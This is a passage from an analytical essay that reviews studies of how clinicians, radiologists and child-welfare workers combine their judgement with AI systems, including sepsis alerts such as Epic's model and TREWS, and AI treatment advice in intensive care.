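An expert can also gather more data. A system might list "neck stiffness not recorded" for a feverish, confused woman, but somebody has to examine her neck. A doctor can also repeat a doubtful blood pressure reading, phone her family, or wait an hour to see whether she improves.

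Finally, an expert can judge which outcome is wanted. Suppose a system correctly estimates that an 88-year-old man with sepsis will probably die without intensive care, but he has told his doctor that he doesn't want it. The doctor then has good reason not to admit him to intensive care. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, make a similar point about child welfare, where a worker may trust a risk score but decide against an investigation because of what the caller said or because the county has recently investigated the family. An experiment that grades workers only on the outcome the score predicts would count some of these decisions as errors.

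### The ceiling on joint gains

The most an expert and an AI system can gain by working together is the score they would get by choosing the correct answer whenever either was right, minus the better of their individual scores. In the example of 100 cases, that is 95 − 85 = 10.

The ceiling on what the person can add depends on how many of the AI's errors the person also makes. In the example, the AI makes 15 errors and the person makes 25. The ceiling would be zero if the person were also wrong in all 15 of the AI's cases, and 15 if the person were right in all of them. The AI would be 85% accurate and the person 75% either way, so accuracy alone isn't enough to tell whether a pair has anything to gain from working together.

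*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions that people's and models' errors must meet for collaboration to help. Current models didn't naturally meet these conditions on a range of real-world forecasting tests, and prompts designed to make the models' errors differ from people's had little effect.

Hemmer and colleagues call this ceiling the "inherent" potential of a pair. They add a "collaborative" potential, which covers cases that neither gets right alone (5 in the example). A radiologist might suspect cancer while the AI reports no tumour, and comparing their evidence might lead her to the right answer, a benign tumour. This is harder than choosing between two answers.

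Pairs rarely reach even the lower ceiling, because the person doesn't know which of the AI's answers are wrong. She has to keep her own answer in those cases and accept the AI's in the others, and each mistake reduces the gain. Hemmer and colleagues illustrate this with 25 invented decisions. The AI gets 13 wrong and the person 15, but both are wrong on only 5, so choosing the right answer whenever either had it would remove 8 of the AI's errors. The pair corrects 3 of those 8, solves 3 of the 5 cases that neither could solve alone, and gets 2 wrong that the AI had right. It makes 9 errors in total, fewer than either alone but well above the 5 that perfect choices would leave.

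### House prices and blurred pictures

Hemmer and colleagues tested two of these sources of complementary performance in online experiments. In the first experiment, 101 people estimated the prices of 15 houses, saw an AI's estimate and gave a final figure. The AI had data on each house's location, size and number of rooms. Some participants also saw a photograph that the AI didn't have.

| Average error | Without photograph | With photograph |
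|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Person with AI | $160,095 | $148,009 |
| Ceiling on the joint gain | $42,995 | $61,970 |
| Actual gain over the AI | $2,985 | $15,071 |

With the photograph, people did significantly better than the AI alone, even though their own estimates were still much worse than the AI's. Without it, they did only slightly better than the AI, and the difference could have been chance. Private information therefore made weaker judges useful, but they wasted most of its value. On houses where their own estimate was closer than the AI's, they gained $27,860 of a possible $61,970. They then lost $12,789 of that gain by ending up further from the true price than necessary, often by moving away from a better AI estimate.

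In the second experiment, the researchers changed which errors the AI made. They asked 144 people to identify everyday objects in distorted pictures, with help from one of two AIs. They trained one in the usual way and the other to do well on pictures that people tend to get wrong, then chose 15 pictures on which both scored 73%.

People scored about 70% alone, 75% with the ordinary AI, and 85% with the AI trained to complement them. The maximum possible gain rose from 6 points to 25, and people also achieved a larger share of it.

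The complementary AI misclassified 34% of the full set of test pictures, compared with 27% for the other AI. A buyer who compared only accuracy would have chosen the AI that helped people less on those 15 pictures. The result may not carry over to medicine. Someone who can make out a dog in a blurred picture knows to reject "airplane", but a doctor often can't be that certain of her own diagnosis.

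### Clinicians who kept their own answers

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) examined seven sets of clinical decisions. Clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final choice. Five of the seven AIs were simulated.

The last two columns below, calculated from the study's published counts, cover cases in which only one side was right at first.

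| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Switched when only the AI was right | Kept their answer when only they were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
| Bleeding risk in the bowel | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% |
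| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
| Growths in the large bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% |

Clinicians working with AI outscored both clinicians alone and the AI alone in the last three tasks, where clinicians alone were already at least slightly better than the AI. In the first four tasks, the AI alone outscored clinicians, whether or not they worked with it. Combining the two could have added at most 9 to 16 points, depending on the task.

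In the first four tasks, clinicians did worse than the AI because they held on to most of their own wrong answers. The answer-first procedure may have encouraged this under-reliance. Campagner and colleagues call the pattern a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages clinicians from correcting its errors. But by their own counts, clinicians held on to 85% to 91% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, so they were not deferring to it.

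Campagner and colleagues also prove a rule for pairs in which the AI is more accurate than the person. If the person never changes an answer that both gave, the pair outscores both the person alone and the AI alone exactly when the person is right in more than half of the cases where they overrule the AI, because each correct override adds one to the AI's score and each wrong one subtracts one. In the knee study, clinicians overruled the AI 440 times and were right 202 times, so they gave 36 fewer correct answers than if they had accepted all of the AI's answers.

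The rule gets harder to satisfy as systems improve. In the example of 100 cases, the AI is right in 20 of the 30 disagreements. A person who always overruled it in those 30 cases would be right only a third of the time. To do better, they would need some way to tell which 10 the AI got wrong.

The large gain on spinal X-rays is based on only 288 decisions. In 26 of them, clinicians changed an answer that the AI had agreed with, so some changes were unrelated to its advice. Of those 26 changes, 16 were for the worse.

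### The average over 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on how well people and AI perform together. It is a meta-analysis of 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, a g of about 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

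| Person with AI, compared with... | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Person alone | +0.64 |
| The better of person and AI | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where the person was stronger | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 |

Vaccaro and colleagues found that people usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Neither including an explanation nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference. They suggest that researchers spend less effort on these two features and more on how to divide the work between people and AI.

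Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the effect of relative skill with one research team's experiments, which used the same interface for different tasks. At detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. At classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

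That is plausible, but part of the difference probably arises because a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. A person who outperforms the AI can keep her own score by ignoring its advice, so any good advice she accepts raises that score. When the AI outperforms her, she can match its score only by deferring to it every time.

Results varied enormously between experiments, so an average effect near zero for explanations could hide some that helped and others that did harm. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the same 74 papers to look for such a split. Only 10 included a condition in which participants learned the right answer after each case. People who had explanations without this feedback did clearly worse with the AI than the better of person or AI alone (g = −0.31, 95% credible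 interval −0.48 to −0.11). People who had both tended to do better than that benchmark (g = 0.30, −0.18 to 0.48), though the estimate is compatible with no gain.

Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only if feedback lets people learn when the AI is reliable. This would fit the experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which participants soon discovered that an AI made obvious mistakes about book reviews. But none of the studies assigned feedback at random, and the few that gave it may have differed from the others in other ways. The conclusion is worth testing in an experiment that assigns feedback at random, but it is a weak basis for telling a hospital that explanations will work once doctors get feedback.

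### Radiologists and the patient's history

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) directly measured the value of facts that an expert has and an AI lacks, which experiments can't do if they give both the same image. The researchers hired 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients under four conditions: the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's reason for ordering the X-ray, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was trained on about 250,000 X-rays but had none of this information.

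Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured the accuracy of each reading by its agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

Seeing the patient's history made the radiologists more accurate, but seeing the AI's predictions did not on average, even though the predictions were more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, and became more accurate when the AI was very confident but less accurate when it was uncertain. The predictions also made unsure radiologists more accurate and confident ones less accurate.

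Someone who combines evidence correctly does no worse, on average, when given more of it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the harm to two mistakes by radiologists, who gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings.

Numbers make the second mistake easier to see. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of pneumonia before anyone looks at the X-ray, and a shadow on the lung raises it to 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. A radiologist sees the shadow and estimates 75%. The AI has detected the same shadow and also estimates 75%. If she treats these as separate pieces of evidence, she multiplies the odds, gets 9 to 1 and becomes 90% sure. But both estimates are based on the same shadow, so she should still be 75% sure.

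Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that underweighting the AI's advice would, by itself, only reduce its benefit, but counting shared evidence twice can make the advice harmful. Explanations could help prevent this double counting, though few experiments have tested that use. If the AI's output showed that its estimate rested on a shadow the radiologist had already considered, the radiologist would have a reason not to count it again.

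Agarwal and colleagues recommend dividing the cases unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes. Either a radiologist or the AI would diagnose most patients alone, and few cases would go to a radiologist using AI. This would use radiologists' knowledge without asking them to combine it with a prediction. But it would also leave some patients with a diagnosis that no radiologist had made or could answer for, a drawback that accuracy scores don't measure.

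### Child welfare workers and faulty scores

A technical fault discovered after Allegheny County introduced its screening tool gave De-Arteaga and colleagues a rare chance to study whether professionals notice real errors by a system already in use. Some database queries were wrongly returning zeros, so the tool calculated certain scores from incomplete information. The researchers later worked out the correct scores and compared them with the ones that call workers had seen.

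Workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They had no explanation of the score, and nobody had told them about the fault.

The workers had the caller's account and access to the administrative records. Suppose the tool received a zero for a family's earlier contact with child welfare services, although the records showed several investigations. A worker who had read the records would have good reason to think a low score was mistaken.

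Testing a system before use can miss this kind of fault. A test on past cases with correct data would not have revealed it, because the fault lay in how the live system collected its data. The tool couldn't allow for the missing information because it had no way to detect that it was missing.

The study doesn't show how accurately the workers judged the risk to the children. The researchers counted a score as wrong if it differed from the one the model should have produced, and that intended score could also have been a poor estimate of risk. Most of the wrong scores were close to the intended ones, so few were a severe test. The researchers also analysed past routine decisions instead of assigning errors at random. Still, the workers were professionals making real decisions, and they resisted bad scores, whereas the hospital clinicians in Jabbour's study followed a biased model. The child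 welfare workers' extra information or longer experience with one tool may explain the difference.

### Whether the system does better without the expert

If an AI system outscores both the expert working alone and the expert using the system, a hospital might do better to remove the expert. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024), a randomised trial with 50 US physicians, provides much of the support for this argument. Physicians who could use GPT-4 alongside ordinary reference sources scored 76% on written cases, compared with 74% for those who had only the ordinary sources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access to it, so those with access gained only a small part of its advantage.

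Later studies found a smaller gap. GPT-4 working alone still outscored the physicians it advised in the trial by Everett and colleagues, and it outscored every group of radiologists tested by Spitzer and colleagues.

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, compared physicians' diagnoses of real emergency patients with those of OpenAI's o1 models at triage, at a doctor's first assessment and at admission. They concluded that the AI outperformed the physicians. Newer models have replaced all of these systems, and doctors are probably less likely to improve on the best current one.

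In the mathematical model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a person and an AI together can outperform either one alone only until the AI becomes so strong that the person's misuse of its advice hurts performance more than the person's own knowledge helps. After that, using the AI alone gives better results. The more the person's information overlaps with the AI's, the sooner that point comes.

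The objection seems to me largely right for diagnosing from a written case. The doctor and the model have the same text, so she has no facts to add that the model lacks, and the model makes fewer mistakes. If diagnosing written cases were her whole job, the evidence would favour letting the model do it.

But a written case already contains much of an expert's work. Someone decided which questions to ask, noticed that the patient's neck was stiff and left out most of what didn't matter. Even in a real emergency record, the model reads only what staff chose to examine and write down. Diagnosing meningitis from a note that mentions a stiff neck doesn't show that the model would have reached the diagnosis if nobody had checked the neck. These comparisons measure one of the four possible contributions, that experts make different errors from the model, and mostly exclude the other three.

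This reply also has limits, because a nurse could collect many of the missing facts and a model could suggest which ones to collect. The argument supports keeping someone at the bedside more strongly than giving that person the final say on the diagnosis. The choice between outcomes is harder to hand over, because the man who refuses intensive care isn't asking for a more accurate estimate of his risk.

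### Physicians' ideas as input to a model

Experts can also improve the AI's answer instead of choosing whether to accept it. Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Physician input improves generative artificial intelligence models' diagnostic performance*, tested this with 35 difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital. Resident physicians listed possible diagnoses, and the researchers gave these lists to several language models. The physicians' combined lists made the models more likely to include the right diagnosis and to rank it first. A single physician's list sometimes improved a model's answer and sometimes made it worse.

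The physicians' diagnoses also became more accurate after they saw the list from OpenAI's o1, the best of the five models. The participants were residents, so consultants might have helped the models more and benefited less from them.

Combining several opinions helps because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, because people and models made systematically different errors. Adding one model to a group of people improved the group's diagnoses, as did adding a person to a group of models. An expert who is less accurate than every model in the group can therefore still improve the result. However, emergency doctors working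 at night seldom have a group of colleagues to consult.

With one clinician and one model, the quality of the clinician's ideas matters much more. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published hospital cases. Each model first diagnosed a case alone. It then received the case with a clinician's diagnoses and proposed next steps, along with an instruction to do its own analysis. One version of the clinician's input included the right diagnosis, while the other left it out and proposed some harmful steps.

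Good input made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely, on average, to include the right diagnosis, while bad input made them 5.4 points less likely to do so. The drop from bad input ranged from almost 30 points for GPT-4o to practically zero for Gemini 3 Pro, and it was smaller for GPT-5 when that model used more computation for reasoning.

Those averages favor including clinicians' input, but the gain helps a doctor less than they suggest. It occurs when her own list already contains the right diagnosis, so the model may only be repeating it, although moving that diagnosis to the top may still help her. The loss occurs when her list lacks the right diagnosis, which is when she most needs the model to suggest something else.

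Models also repeated dangerous advice. Independent clinicians had graded each harmful step by how badly it could injure a patient. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that could lead to death, compared with 26% for GPT-5 and 11% for Gemini 3 Pro, both at their highest reasoning settings.

Two precautions reduced the problem. The researchers ran each model 20 times on the same case and kept only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. Across all models, this cut the share of potentially fatal steps that got through from 32% to 5%. In three newer models, telling the AI that the clinician was unsure recovered the accuracy lost to bad input and preserved the benefit of good input. A doctor can do this without new software, provided she realises she is unsure.

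## Sepsis and emergency care: where experts and systems meet

A doctor who suspects sepsis usually has to act before anyone can confirm it. A patient can die within hours of the first symptoms, but a blood culture takes at least eight hours to show whether there are bacteria in the blood. The doctor has to predict as well as diagnose, because a patient who doesn't have sepsis at noon may have it by evening. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, contrast this with looking for cancer cells in an image, where a clinician makes one judgement with all the information in front of her.

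One paper divides the diagnosis of sepsis into four steps. A doctor seeing a feverish, confused patient first thinks of possible causes, such as a urinary infection that has led to sepsis. She then orders tests that could tell these causes apart, and revises her ideas when the results arrive. Finally, she decides whether to treat the patient, test further, or wait. An AI system could help at any of these steps, but the most widely used sepsis alert in the US addresses only the last.

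### An alert that clinicians ignored

That alert is the Epic Sepsis Model, which is built into the hospital records system sold by Epic. It calculates a risk score from the patient's record and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Zhang and colleagues interviewed five physicians and a nurse who dealt with sepsis in their daily work and had used the alert, and all six ignored it.

Their first complaint was that the alert came too late. One emergency physician said that a department relying on it would usually be three to four hours behind its own doctors. Sometimes a doctor had already diagnosed sepsis, recorded it and ordered antibiotics by the time the system flagged possible sepsis. Hospital policy still required staff to respond. A nurse could silence the alert briefly, but then it fired again. The same physician pointed out that emergency doctors already face more than 20 interruptions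 an hour, so they learn to ignore an inaccurate alert.

Four of the six also found the score hard to interpret. They couldn't see why an obvious case of sepsis sometimes scored lower than a doubtful one. The system listed how much each factor had contributed, but the list was several clicks away and only one of the six knew about it. For the other five, the alert was in practice a recommendation without an explanation. The one who knew about the list still wanted more explanation, and doubted that a more accurate model would change anything while staff were unsure how it worked.

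Zhang and colleagues conclude that the alert's basic flaw was that it competed with clinicians over the final decision and gave them no help with the earlier steps. One physician complained that it "tries to just make a decision" and then expects him to act on it. Another said it would make little difference whether the score was 10% or 90%, but that they would welcome a reminder to consider sepsis.

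The competition theory may be right, but evidence from six people recruited through professional contacts can't settle it. An alert that is late and often wrong would probably fail even if nobody felt threatened by it, so the alert's accuracy matters.

### What the alerts got right

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports an external validation, a test on patients whose records the developer had not used. The model detected 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs across validations that range from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

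The first version used antibiotics as an input. A score that rises because a doctor has ordered antibiotics will tend to flag a patient she is already treating, which would fit the complaints Zhang and colleagues heard.

Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, with the old version running silently for comparison. The new version performed better at all four, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. But at a threshold that detected 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

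The lowest figure came from the University of Michigan, where about 41 of every 1,000 patients in the analysis developed sepsis. The model would flag 25 of those 41 and miss the other 16. It would also flag about 163 patients without sepsis, so a doctor who examined everyone it flagged would find one case for every seven or eight patients.

The new version also partly addresses the complaint about lateness. In the cases it detected, its median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, such as ordering antibiotics or a lactate test. But Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues had to exclude 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because those patients already met the criteria within that hour. The model therefore has little to offer when emergency physicians first see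 a patient, which is when those interviewed most wanted help.

In August 2025 the new version was running in 731 hospitals, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the old one.

### An alert that clinicians accepted

Clinicians can accept a sepsis alert without understanding how it works. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at a 285-bed hospital that used the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). TREWS learns patterns of sepsis risk from past patients' records. It had replaced a fixed-rule alert that one physician called "irritating" because it kept prompting staff to repeat a lactate test even after they had ruled out sepsis.

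None of the 20 fully understood TREWS, and some wrongly thought it checked measurements against fixed limits, as the old alert had. Some were curious to learn more, but they didn't think seeing the system's logic for an individual patient would change their decisions. The system could show which measurements had mattered most, but staff rarely had time to look.

Their trust came instead from watching how TREWS behaved with different kinds of patients, hearing colleagues recommend it and reading about how its developers had tested it. They could also question the developers and ask for changes to the display or to the alert's sensitivity. They called it a "second pair of eyes" that helped them decide whom to see next, and they remained responsible for the diagnosis. Several still had some of the same worries, fearing that colleagues would stop assessing patients for themselves or that regulators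 would use such systems to force treatment on patients whose doctors disagreed.

It probably helped that the developers, responding to clinicians' feedback, had TREWS send an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction appeared. A doctor could then verify the alert at the bedside. Henry and colleagues suggest that an alert sent before there is anything to see may lead doctors to reject the recommendation and trust the system less.

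| | Epic, version 1 | Epic, version 2 | TREWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where tested | One external validation | Four health systems | Five hospitals |
| Sepsis cases detected | 33% | 60% (threshold set by the researchers) | 82% |
| Flagged patients or alerts that were correct | 12% | 13% to 26% | 38% of the alerts that clinicians evaluated |

These columns are only roughly comparable. Clinicians confirmed or rejected the TREWS alerts, while Wong and colleagues applied fixed criteria to the records. TREWS also issued alerts only after organ dysfunction, which makes sepsis easier to recognise. Still, clinicians responded within the system to 89% of its 31,591 alerts, so its acceptance went well beyond the 20 people interviewed. The interviews can't show whether patients did better.

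In the two interview studies, clinicians using Epic's alert wanted it earlier, while those using TREWS got theirs later and were content. An early alert could save more time but gives the doctor less to check, while she can easily check a late one but may learn nothing new from it. An alert is useful after the first measurable sign appears but before staff notice that sign. When Henry and colleagues asked what would persuade clinicians to act before symptoms appeared, some wanted evidence from a clinical trial. Others said they would need to dismiss an alert and then see the patient develop sepsis.

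Clinicians who have not yet used an alert express more interest in the reasons behind it. Hospital staff interviewed for *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* wanted to learn, before an alert went live, how developers had built it and which factors went into its predictions. This fits Rahman and colleagues' conclusion that explanations matter most to new users. But the Epic users were experienced and still wanted explanations, as did the call screeners in Allegheny County.

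### A system that suggests the next test

Zhang and colleagues built a prototype, SepsisLab, to help with the earlier steps. It estimates a patient's risk of sepsis now and over the next four hours, and draws the forecast as a line inside a shaded band. A wide band means the estimate is very uncertain, often because the patient has had few laboratory tests. The system ranks the missing tests by how much each is expected to narrow the band.

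It does this by filling in the gaps many times over. If nobody has measured a patient's lactate, the system draws plausible values from a bell-shaped distribution and calculates the risk for each one. If the risk hardly changes, the missing result doesn't matter much. If it swings widely, the result would be informative. To compare tests, the system imagines 500 possible results for each and works out how much uncertainty would remain on average:

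value of a test = present uncertainty − average uncertainty once the result is known

A second measure decides whether to ask for more tests at all. For an estimated risk *p*, the system calculates the entropy:

entropy = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log (1 − *p*)

The entropy, calculated with base-2 logarithms, is 1 when the predicted risk is 50%, about 0.47 when it is 90%, and close to 0 when it is near 0% or 100%. SepsisLab recommends more tests when the entropy is above a chosen limit.

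Suppose the band around the confused woman's risk runs from 25% to 75%. The display might show that a lactate result should narrow this 50-point band to about 30 points, while a white cell count would narrow it only to 45. Her doctor can click on either test, or both, and see the expected change before taking any blood. The doctor then has a reason to order a particular test and can check the forecast against the result.

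The method selected tests well on past patients' records. The model's AUC was 0.79 with no laboratory results, 0.89 with only the 9.6% of results that the method selected, and 0.90 with all of them.

But the test that most reduces the model's uncertainty isn't always the one the doctor needs. If she would give antibiotics whether the risk was 40% or 70%, narrowing the estimate within that range won't change what she does, and waiting for the result could delay treatment. Ranking tests by whether their results would change the treatment might help her more, though it would require a model of treatment as well as of risk.

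Only six clinicians evaluated SepsisLab, the same six who had criticised Epic's alert. Each spent about 30 minutes with the prototype and the records of ten past patients. All six liked the forecast and the suggested tests, and some said that the system no longer felt like a competitor. One warned against showing too much at once, and others wondered how reliable such a complicated model would be. Nobody measured whether the clinicians diagnosed sepsis sooner or more accurately, and nobody used the system to treat patients. The study therefore shows that these clinicians wanted this kind of support, which they had helped to design through their earlier interviews.

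### Four ways of using treatment advice

After diagnosing sepsis, doctors still disagree about how to treat it. Low blood pressure can deprive the organs of oxygen. Intravenous fluid may raise the pressure but can also build up in the lungs, while vasopressors raise it by tightening the blood vessels. Guidelines leave room for judgement about how much of each to give and when, so experiments on these decisions often have no agreed right answer.

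In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat four patients from past records. They rebuilt the AI Clinician, a well-known system that sorts patients into 750 groups and learns which of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses is associated with the best survival in each group. They chose moments when its advice differed from what most doctors had done.

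Each clinician treated one patient without AI and a second with a written AI recommendation. For the third, they also saw a SHAP chart, and for the fourth, a chart that ranked five treatments and showed how often doctors had chosen each.

The clinicians fell into four groups:

| Pattern | Clinicians | Use of the advice | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | It never affected their decisions | Gave fluid because the patient was young and had no heart problems |
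| Negotiate | 12 | They accepted some parts and changed or postponed others | Gave fluid first and kept the recommended vasopressor in reserve |
| Consider | 3 | They accepted all of it or none | Followed it for a patient they felt unsure about and dismissed it for another |
| Rely | 2 | They accepted at least part of it every time | Chose the treatment with the highest score because the data looked good |

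Half of the clinicians negotiated. An experiment that recorded only agreement or disagreement would have missed this, because a doctor who gives fluid now and plans a vasopressor in two hours has neither accepted nor rejected advice to give both at once. However, each clinician made only three decisions with AI, so some might have been grouped differently if they had seen more patients.

Explanations improved clinicians' opinions of the system. On seven-point scales, they rated it 0.83 points more useful with the SHAP chart than with text alone, and rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. But they agreed with its full recommendation about 42% of the time in every version, while clinicians without AI chose the same treatment 33% of the time. Since everyone saw the versions in the same order, growing familiarity with the system may also have affected the ratings.

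Another weakness of the SHAP chart was that it explained why the system had put a patient in a particular group but not why a treatment suited that group. One clinician assumed that the advice depended on the pressure in a large vein near the heart, then saw that the chart featured a kidney measurement instead. The clinician spent extra effort guessing what the recommendation was based on. This may be why clinicians tended to rate cases as harder when they had explanations.

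Clinicians also objected to the advice itself. The system sometimes recommended 75 ml of fluid over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". Eight clinicians expected it to follow the guidelines and became sceptical when it didn't, although a system that only repeated the guidelines would add little.

Eleven of the 24 said they would settle their doubts at the bedside. They could raise the patient's legs, which sends blood back towards the heart and shows whether more fluid is likely to help, or look at the heart with ultrasound. One said this would provide one or two pieces of better data than the algorithm had. An explanation of the algorithm's data couldn't supply that missing information.

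### Influence without explanation

A larger experiment separated the effect of advice from the effect of its explanation. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor for 16 patients each. Every doctor prescribed for some patients without help, some after seeing other doctors' doses, some after seeing the AI Clinician's suggested doses, and some after seeing the AI's doses with a list of feature importance.

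| What doctors saw | Average change in fluid (ml per hour) | Average change in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (not significant) | 0.04 (not significant) |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's doses with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The changes are relative to what doctors prescribed for the same patients without help. The AI's advice influenced prescriptions, but adding an explanation made no detectable difference. Doctors spent roughly 80 seconds per patient in every condition, so they probably didn't study the explanations at length. On average, senior doctors rated the explanations 1.97 out of 5 for usefulness, and the other doctors rated them 2.22. Some doctors said the listed variables made little physiological sense.

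These results concern only persuasion. There is no agreed right dose, so a larger change could be an improvement or a mistake. Nagendran and colleagues also used only a simple explanation, and a recommended dose without an explanation may already have persuaded everyone who could be persuaded.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, tested whether doctors would stop dangerous AI advice. In a simulated ward, 38 intensive care physicians each treated six patients with sepsis, using a mannequin, a working monitor and a paper chart, with a member of the research team playing the nurse. The researchers wrote the AI's advice themselves, and for two of the six patients they made it unsafe by recommending extremely high or low doses. One example was a large increase in vasopressors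 for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

Physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to give the recommended doses automatically, or 92% including cases where they asked for a senior opinion. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe ones. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, since doctors often disagree about doses, but others were probably under-reliance. The nurse's scripted attempts to change physicians' minds about unsafe advice succeeded only 5% of the time.

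The screen offered four kinds of explanation, including feature importance and similar past cases. Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the physicians, who looked at the AI's screen 37% more often when its advice was unsafe. However, they didn't look more at the explanations or go back to the chart or monitor to find out what was wrong. They seem to have recognised a dangerous dose from what they already knew.

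This is more reassuring than Jabbour's respiratory failure experiment, in which clinicians often followed a biased model. But a wildly wrong dose is much easier to notice than a plausible wrong diagnosis. Festor and colleagues' study also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations prevented any errors. It does show that physicians paid no extra attention to the explanations when the recommended dose was wrong and they most needed a warning.

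### Weak advice in hard cases

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when neither the doctor nor the system is reliable. The system, which had produced the reasoning cues, finds the 100 most similar past patients and groups them by the treatment they received. It compares 12 plans, which combine four fluid decisions with three vasopressor decisions, and recommends the one with the lowest death rate.

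This is easy to describe, but when 100 patients are divided among as many as 12 plans, the death rate for a plan may depend on only a few people. As with the reasoning cues, differences in outcome may also reflect how ill the patients were.

The system's choices appeared better overall than the original doctors' when evaluated on the records of 6,928 other patients. But its estimated advantage disappeared for patients who had abnormal results in many organ systems or whose plausible treatments differed widely. Doctors are most likely to want help with these patients, so the researchers built an experiment around six of them.

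One patient was a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection and a blood pressure of 71/53. She had already received a litre of fluid, and faint crackles in her lungs suggested that more fluid might harm her. Her lab results weren't back yet. A physician had to choose a plan for the next four hours from a list of 14 to 16 options.

The 228 participants were US critical care physicians, 92% with at least five years' experience in intensive care. Each treated four to six of the patients, one without AI. For the other patients, one group saw a single recommended treatment, a second saw two or three options to consider, and a third saw one to three options to avoid. Five sepsis experts, who hadn't seen the AI's output, had rated every plan from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help). The researchers called a plan optimal if it had the highest rating for that patient, and up to four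 plans could tie.

| What physicians saw | Chose an optimal plan | Would have done so by always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians did significantly better with a single recommendation than with a list of options to avoid. None of the three kinds of advice led to significantly different results than deciding unaided, although the single recommendation came fairly close (p = 0.077). The researchers had expected the less prescriptive lists to protect physicians from bad advice, but the lists didn't.

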